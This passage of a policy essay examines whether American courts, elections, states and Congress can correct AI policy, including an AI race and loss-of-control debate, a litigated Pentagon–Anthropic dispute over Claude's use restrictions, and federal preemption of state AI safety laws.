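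The physicist Max Tegmark objects to the race itself. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he attacked a strategy that Amodei had endorsed, in which a coalition of democracies develops AI quickly and blocks its adversaries' access to chips. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race", which leaves the winner no better off than the loser, because he expects the winner to build machines that nobody knows how to control. Amodei had hoped that a democratic victory would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed, but Tegmark expected an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother. The quality of American courts and newspapers would then make no difference, because nobody would be obeying them.

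Tegmark wanted each country to adopt safety standards in its own interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and to allow only AI that its developers can show is controllable. Several readers doubted this was stable. Controllable systems could help people build uncontrollable ones, and a country that gave up its most capable models might fall behind. One reader thought the disagreement depended mainly on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark replied that even someone who feared tyranny far more would be crazy to build such AI without a convincing plan for controlling it.

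A rough calculation shows how these two dangers interact. Suppose a Chinese lead would end in lasting tyranny 60 percent of the time. If America races, it leads 90 percent of the time, and people keep control of AI 80 percent of the time. If it goes more slowly, it leads only 60 percent of the time, but people keep control 90 percent of the time. A good outcome means people keep control and avoid lasting tyranny.

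| Chance that an American lead ends in tyranny | Chance of a good outcome if America races | Chance of a good outcome if it goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 58% |
| 38% | 48% | 48% |
| 50% | 39% | 41% |

With strong American checks, racing is slightly better than going slowly. Once the American risk of tyranny passes about 38 percent, going slowly is better, even though China remains the more dangerous leader in every row. If racing cut the chance of keeping control to 70 percent, going slowly would be better in all three rows. These inputs are guesses, and people who disagree about them will reach different answers. But even if American leadership is safer than Chinese leadership, how fast to go also depends on how much safer it is and how much the extra speed lowers the chance of keeping control.

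### People who cannot vote in American elections

About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the post that began the LessWrong discussion, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each country's AI. Self-correction protects non-citizens less than it protects Americans, because someone with the power to stop a harm must first see it as a mistake.

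American checks can give foreigners little protection, as they did in the case of Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen. The CIA mistook him for a terrorism suspect and held him in Afghanistan for about four months in 2004, then released him on a road in Albania. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it could have exposed state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, which had handed him to the CIA, to pay him €60,000. Most foreigners with a similar complaint would do no better in American courts, since the main statute that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence excludes claims that arise abroad.

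The American press sometimes helps where the courts do not. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first defended it as a strike on a terrorist. *The New York Times* then showed that the targeted driver worked for an aid organisation, and a week later the military admitted its mistake but punished nobody. Journalists had detected the mistake and shown who was responsible, but the victims' relatives had no vote they could use to demand more. China has no newspaper free to investigate its own army in this way, so the comparison still favours the United States, though by less than it would if the victims were Americans.

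Foreigners have also depended on the conscience of individual soldiers. During the My Lai massacre, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, partly because trained people are more likely than machines to object to unlawful orders. He would allow such weapons against foreign adversaries, provided they respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders. That is better than blind obedience, but all of those authorities would be American. Foreign civilians would lose the protection of soldiers who might object, without gaining any say over the rules that replaced them.

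*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that America's allies have leverage over an American AI project because they control resources it needs. The machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and most of the chips come from Taiwan. But America's allies in East Asia rely on the United States for defence against China, so they can't easily withhold what it needs. Amodei would invite more countries into a democratic coalition. Its members would share chips and the benefits of AI, and reject AI-powered repression. They could press one another to keep those promises, but this would work on the United States only if it needed the other members enough to listen.

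Countries with nothing America needs can still choose between American and Chinese suppliers. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, Chinese companies no longer compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. The company regards that as a success for democratic values, and it may well spare some people from Chinese surveillance equipment. But a government in Nairobi or Jakarta that was unhappy with an American system could no longer threaten to buy a Chinese one.

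## Whether American checks are holding against the executive

The case for American leadership assumes that American checks still work, and President Trump's second term, which began in January 2025, has tested them repeatedly. The results show how strong the checks are while people still staff nearly all of the government, but not how well they would work with AI officials.

### What the democracy ratings measure

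The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks experts to rate countries on questions such as whether the government obeys the courts. It normally seeks at least five experts per question, and its statistical model adjusts for differences in how harsh and consistent they are. In March 2026, V-Dem reported that the American score for liberal democracy had fallen 24 percent in a year, and it stopped classifying the country as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. The experts' ratings of Congress's ability to restrain the president had fallen by about a third, while their ratings of elections had hardly changed.

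V-Dem's formula explains how a country can lose so much while its elections stay the same. It combines an electoral index, E, with a liberal index, L, which covers courts, the legislature's control of the executive and individual rights. Both run from 0 to 1:

Score = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

A country with E at 0.8 and L at 0.9 scores about 0.72. If L drops to 0.6 and E stays the same, the score drops to about 0.54, a quarter lower. These are not the actual American values, but the pattern is similar.

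Freedom House recorded a much smaller decline. Its analysts award up to four points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, and they lowered the American total for 2025 from 84 to 81. Only a few of the questions concern restraints on the executive, so a president could escape most of those restraints without the country losing many points. V-Dem's liberal index is more relevant to self-correction but harder for an outsider to verify.

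Bright Line Watch surveys several hundred political scientists at American universities, who rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. Their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, the largest drop since the surveys began in 2017.

All three ratings depend on expert judgement, and American academics lean left. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts around the world may have become more pessimistic without democracy getting worse. They looked at objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. By that measure the United States looks healthy, since the president's party lost the White House in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Researchers connected with V-Dem replied that they had found little evidence of experts becoming harsher. They also argued that modern leaders often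 weaken courts and the press while still holding elections.

The reply is persuasive for the American case, because an election lost in 2024 is no evidence about whether a president obeyed a judge in 2025. But partisan feeling could still have exaggerated V-Dem's drop, and the three surveys are not independent because they asked similar people. It is better to check them against something that people with different politics can count.

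### How often countries recover

Democratic decline is often temporary. Marina Nord and four colleagues at V-Dem (2025) examined every episode since 1900 in which a country became less democratic. The country soon turned around in 52 percent of all episodes and in 73 percent of those in the last 30 years. Nine in ten of these "U-turns" brought democracy back to its earlier level or higher.

Some of the 102 U-turns are poor examples of self-correction. Nord and colleagues include cases in which foreign powers intervened, and others in which an authoritarian government relaxed its control for its own purposes. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), by Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr, raises a more serious problem. Most of the countries it followed after an apparent recovery were becoming less democratic again within about five years. A new government inherits weakened courts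 and angry parties from its predecessor, and the predecessor's voters are still there.

These findings are compatible, because Nord and colleagues counted how many countries recovered and Bianchi and colleagues asked how long the recovery lasted. Together they suggest that Americans have a good chance of reversing the decline but a worse chance of sustaining the recovery. Neither study has many cases that resemble the United States, which is richer than most of the countries studied and has held elections for much longer.

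South Korea's recovery was unusually fast. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted it down within about three hours. They had time partly because many of the soldiers he sent to the assembly moved slowly or avoided using force.

### Orders obeyed and orders broken

Court orders provide the best countable evidence, because somebody usually records whether the government followed them. The government has generally complied on the most prominent questions. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump send the National Guard into Chicago, and about a week later he said he would withdraw troops from Chicago and two other cities. When the Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026, the administration stopped collecting them, though Trump announced new tariffs under a different law on the day of the ruling.

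The record is worse in cases about individual immigrants. The government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador in March 2025 although an immigration judge had forbidden it. The Supreme Court told the government in April to facilitate his return, but he was not brought back until June. In another case that March, officials flew Venezuelans to a Salvadoran prison after Judge James Boasberg had told them to turn the planes around. He found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, but appeals judges interrupted his inquiry more than once.

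Many of the later violations came in habeas corpus cases, in which a prisoner asks a judge to rule on whether his detention is lawful. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, now tracks the government's non-compliance in these cases. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that immigration officials had violated in 74 cases since the start of that month. His list is hard to dismiss as partisan, because he once clerked for the conservative justice Antonin Scalia and was appointed by President George W. Bush.

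Immigration cases in New Jersey give a rough idea of how often the government violates court orders. The Justice Department reviewed about 550 cases there and admitted to more than 50 violations, or about one for every ten cases. It described them as unintentional. Some were missed deadlines, which could easily happen in an overworked office, but officials had also moved detainees out of the state after judges had told them not to.

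Compliance is more reliable in prominent cases than in obscure ones because more people would notice a violation. The public notices if soldiers stay in Chicago, but only a detainee's lawyer and family may notice that the detainee has been flown to Texas. It matters that the administration has not claimed a general right to ignore courts, but compliance still becomes less reliable as the number of orders grows and fewer people watch each one. If an agency used AI to decide thousands of cases a day, courts would have many more orders to enforce.

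### Removing the officials who object

The president has also gained more power over officials whom Congress had tried to protect from being fired. In May 2025, the Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Wilcox* let him keep two such officials out of office while their lawsuits continued. One of them, Cathy Harris, had sat on the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board hears appeals from federal employees who say their agency punished them unlawfully, so its membership matters to an official deciding whether to refuse an illegal order.

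In September 2025 the Court also let him remove Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, and it agreed to consider overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners like her. By contrast, it left Lisa Cook in her post at the Federal Reserve while it considered her case. Even temporary orders can weaken a check on the executive, because a commissioner who is out of office during her lawsuit cannot object to anything in the meantime.

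President Trump dismissed about 17 of the departments' inspectors general in his first week back in office. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them because he could have lawfully dismissed them again after 30 days. In terms of the five steps of self-correction, the court identified the mistake but could not repair it.

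### A supplier refuses

The most direct test involving AI began as a contract negotiation between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. These terms had not troubled the department, which gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

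That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

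Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating the company as indispensable rather than as a danger to national security.

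Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here."

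Officials across the government obeyed quickly. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude on the Saturday. Some agencies took only interim steps or none, and private objections probably wouldn't appear in the court's record. Still, a social media post was enough to make much of the government drop a supplier within a week. This fits La Boétie's argument that a ruler's power depends on other people's obedience. The public refusal came from a contractor, which had lawyers, money and other customers.

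### How the first court ruled

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Lin heard the first case, which also covered the two social media posts. On March 26 she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops the government from acting while a case continues. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, by Wiley, a law firm that advises contractors, reports that the federal purchasing agency announced on April 3, about five weeks after the president's post, that it was restoring Anthropic's products. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction.

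Part of the correction happened before Lin ruled. Hegseth had forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that government lawyers told her the designation did not stop those contractors from using Claude in other work. The lawyers would have struggled to find a legal basis for claiming otherwise. Having to defend an order in court can lead the government to narrow it to what its lawyers are willing to argue.

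Lin gave her final ruling in the Northern District of California on August 27, without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memorandum had warned of hidden "backdoors", but Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department was running it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and it based this heavily on the company's statements to the press.

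The government's later behavior also influenced her. In April it was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new and more powerful model, and according to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes officials defending the supply chain label in May while looking for ways to adopt Mythos against cyber threats. The government would be unlikely to seek to adopt the model if it truly feared sabotage.

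Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president's order had violated the separation of powers, and she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. She objected to the wider punishment, writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliating against critics.

### Why the second court disagreed

The second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Both decisions could stand because the two courts applied different laws to partly different actions.

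| | Judge Lin's case | The D.C. Circuit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Main government actions at issue | The president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and one designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
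| Who had to prove the motive | The government, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive | Anthropic |
| Result | Mostly unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The wording of the second statute helped the government because it referred to a person rather than an adversary, and an American company that openly negotiates a contract is hard to describe as an adversary. The remaining question was whether the company might "manipulate" its product. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive.

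Henderson thought this reading defeated the law's purpose. Because the same sentence refers to sabotage and malicious functions, she concluded that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the record of Congress's deliberations contradicts the majority's reliance on a dictionary.

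Her warning is the most important part of the case for anyone who hopes that AI itself will refuse unlawful orders. The majority counted it against Anthropic that the company builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Law-following AI would have similar restrictions, so on the majority's reading a secretary of war might be able to exclude it if he thought it would refuse too much.

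The two courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the Northern District of California, Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. In another incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Lin emphasised that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection to that use. The D.C. Circuit majority emphasised that the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Both views can be right, because a commander could reasonably want a supplier who never raises such questions, even if his current supplier would never sabotage anything.

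### Whether the government was punishing speech

Of the three judges who have decided whether this was retaliation, Lin said it was, and Katsas and Rao said it was not. Henderson did not need to reach the question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had responded by giving it more work. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he refused the contract term. The majority concluded that this refusal, which the First Amendment does not protect in the same way as the campaigning, caused the designation.

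Lin used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. The two restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms for two years without anyone calling the company a risk. The public quarrel was new in February, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement.

The timing does not establish the department's motive, because Amodei rejected the term and criticised the department's position in the same statement. Michael also cited both in his memorandum, writing that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Because the evidence is mixed, it matters a great deal who has to prove the motive, and the courts used different rules. The breadth of the original orders supports Lin's view, because a department that only wanted a dependable supplier had no need to stop contractors from using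 Claude in their civilian business. But this argument is stronger against Hegseth's post than against the narrower exclusion that the appeals court reviewed.

### Deference in wartime

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" risk of financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

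Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, expected this kind of judicial deference to strengthen presidents. Judges have good reasons to defer, since they know less than generals about what an army needs, and a wrong order could get people killed. But more was at stake than the harm to one company. If firms learn that they can lose their business for refusing the government, fewer will refuse, and no court will hear about the uses they quietly accepted. In Lin's court, several trade associations said their members feared similar treatment.

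Madison worried that officials would feel dependent on whoever had appointed them. President Trump appointed both Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Henderson is an exception to the pattern, because the first President Bush appointed her, yet she called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026). Four judges are too few to show that appointments decided the outcome, but the division is a reason not to count the courts as fully independent of the president they are checking.

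### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government has a serious democratic argument, which is that voters elect the president and Congress but did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The appeals court majority made the point more calmly, saying that in a republic the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Americans who admire Anthropic's two restrictions might object if a supplier with different politics forbade the government to use its AI to investigate discrimination, for example.

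The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's side, argues in *In Claude We Trust?* that if Anthropic fears lawful mass surveillance, it should raise that with Congress rather than in a contract dispute. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there who filed a brief for the government, accepted that judges may review claims of national security. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

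Anthropic says it never asked for a veto. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, testified that the company had offered a clause stating that the licence gave it no right "to control or veto" the department's lawful operational decisions, as *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules* recounts. Anthropic also publicly offered to supply its models at nominal cost until the military had replaced them. Michael's sworn declaration partly supports the department, however. He said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. A commander who had to call a company during an operation could fairly describe that as a veto, at least until he had another supplier.

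If a company declines a government job and another supplier exists, elected officials can still hire that supplier, so the refusal takes nothing away from voters. If the company sold the only system capable of the work, its refusal would decide the policy. The democratic objection to such refusals is therefore strong only when one company has a monopoly, and in early 2026 several companies were competing. The objection also gives the government a reason to stop buying from Anthropic, which Lin accepted that it could do, but no reason to tell private firms to stop doing business with it.

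Sending the question to Congress is right in principle, but "all lawful uses" allows whatever Congress has not yet forbidden. If Amodei is right that the law lags behind AI surveillance, the government would get what it wants until Congress legislates.

### What the refusal achieved

Optimists can cite considerable evidence that the checks are holding. A company defied the president and the secretary of war, who had threatened to ruin it, and it kept operating. A judge restored its access to civilian agencies, the government obeyed her, and the public learned which uses the military had refused to rule out. In China, no company could have expected to win such a dispute in court.

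Anthropic's stand made the military's demand public but did not block it, and the military did not have to give up much. According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*, OpenAI signed an agreement within hours of the breakdown to provide AI for classified work, with negotiated limits that leave room for interpretation. The Pentagon later announced deals with Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others, which agreed to "any lawful use". The government can replace a supplier as it can an official, and here several companies were ready to step in.

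Anthropic had an advantage that a civil servant lacks, because the government still wanted its best product. This gave the company influence in April, when officials were eager to use Mythos's abilities, but the influence would disappear if a more compliant rival caught up. Few suppliers could have afforded the fight. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and a contractor with one product and one customer would probably have signed.

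Neither ruling has ended the dispute. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was likely to appeal Lin's decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit instead of a panel of three. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

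By November 20, when Morse wrote, the exclusion had been in force for more than eight months. Hegseth had given the military six months to replace Claude. If the full court rules the exclusion unlawful, Anthropic will regain the right to compete for work that its rivals are already doing.

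## Whether states, Congress and voters are correcting AI policy

Courts can stop a president from punishing an AI company, but legislators decide how carefully the company must test its models. Most of the legislators who have acted are in state legislatures. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, while state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 alone (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). AI policy is therefore a good test of federalism and elections. If these checks work, states should try out rules and copy the good ones, and voters who dislike national policy should be able to change it.

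### What the first state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a safety report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

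New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

Neither state can use these laws to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. California's legislators passed a tougher bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislators voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated the ban's removal before she signed the bill. The two laws help outsiders detect a mistake and work out who made it, but mostly leave the developer to decide whether to correct it.

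States have started to build on each other's work, as Justice Brandeis hoped they would. In June 2026 Illinois legislators sent their governor a bill that borrowed from the California and New York laws and added an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that members of both parties supported it almost unanimously. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Connecticut has required employers since October to disclose in official layoff notices whether AI was involved. If employers report honestly, other states will learn something about AI and jobs that nobody now measures well.

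### Federal attempts to stop the states

Preemption means federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Republicans in Congress and the administration have tried to preempt state AI laws in several ways since spring 2025, and some Democrats joined them on two bills in summer 2026.

| Attempt | Intended effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Ban state and local regulation of AI | The Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99–1 |
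| Defence bill, late 2025 | Ban enforcement of state AI laws | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge state laws in court and withhold federal money | In force, but no court has struck down a state AI law under it |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Declare that federal rules already override some state laws | Still a proposal |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Override state laws on AI development for three years | A discussion draft, from which its sponsors drew the FRONTIER Act |
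| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties for developers in three areas | Not enacted, and one sponsor now wants stronger state laws to survive |

The Senate's vote against the moratorium in July 2025 is the clearest success for the optimists. Senator Ted Cruz had argued that state regulation would impede growth. State attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators objected, and senators dropped the moratorium before it could do any harm. But four months later House leaders were looking for a way to put similar language into the annual defence bill, and President Trump encouraged them. He wanted "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily.

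When that failed too, he signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered a problem, and threatened to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

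A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, but an executive order only instructs federal officials. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The administration can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress has allowed. One likely argument is that a state may not regulate commerce across the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost.

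The Federal Trade Commission has tried a related argument. On July 1, 2026, after President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, who might have dissented, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's actions has been a statute.

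### Colorado changed its law before a judge ruled

An order with little legal force can still put pressure on a state. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it in April 2026, and the Justice Department went to court as well. On May 14, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI was used to make a decision about them. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favorably, as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results.

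The threats probably mattered, but Colorado was already backing away. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, months before the executive order. Legislators may have concluded that the law was badly designed, in which case the state was learning from its own experiment. The size of the federal role is also unclear. ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no indication that it would sue over a state's AI law, while Broadband Breakfast lists the Justice Department's suit among those Colorado faced.

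The replacement takes effect in January 2027. In October, xAI's suit was continuing, Colorado had suspended enforcement, and its attorney general was preparing a hearing on detailed rules. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the federal commission's July proposal targeted the version Colorado had already repealed.

### What Congress might offer in exchange

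Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would create federal duties much like California's, again for developers with revenue above $500 million, and fine violators up to $1 million a day. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

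According to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the preempted laws would include a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. The bill would also "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the document, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it set a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum.

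The sponsors narrowed their plan in July with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The only new state duties for developers it would bar are those on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that use AI. In November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one. That answers Carson's objection in principle, but someone would still have to decide which of two different laws protects people more, and companies would have a strong incentive to litigate that.

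### A laboratory or a patchwork

The democratic case against state AI regulation deserves more attention than supporters of regulation usually give it. Many leading AI companies are in California, and a developer that sells one model everywhere will tend to build it to the strictest state's rules. A voter in Ohio then lives under a law passed by California legislators, whom she cannot vote out if they make a mistake that hurts her. She is represented in Congress, and federal agencies also know things about foreign threats that California's government does not.

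The separate complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for safety laws. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's longer one. A patchwork causes serious trouble when one state requires what another forbids, or when a small firm has to follow dozens of laws on hiring, chatbots and medical advice. But the safety laws' main duties apply to companies that can afford lawyers.

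The Great American AI Act would therefore do little about the patchwork, because it would leave alone the many, varied laws on using models and override only the few, similar laws on developing them. It makes more sense as an answer to the Ohio voter. Developers train a model once, so one state's rule on training affects every state, while a rule on how landlords in Denver may use the model mostly affects Colorado.

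But a ceiling makes everyone depend on Congress to notice and fix the next problem. Suppose a new danger appears, and Congress has a 10 percent chance of acting on it in any year, while five large states each have a 20 percent chance. If they all act independently, the chance that at least one of them acts within three years is about 97 percent. With the states shut out, it is 27 percent. If the five states always move together, so that they count as one, it is 63 percent, still more than twice the chance with Congress alone. These numbers are invented, though Congress's record on AI suggests that 10 percent a year is not unfairly low. They also don't measure whether the action taken would be wise.

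The three-year limit makes the ceiling less dangerous, because the states would get their power back if Congress did nothing. But three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could extend the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, proposed the sensible standard that a national law "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and he thought the June draft didn't meet it.

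### Attorneys general go to court

States can also act without passing new laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

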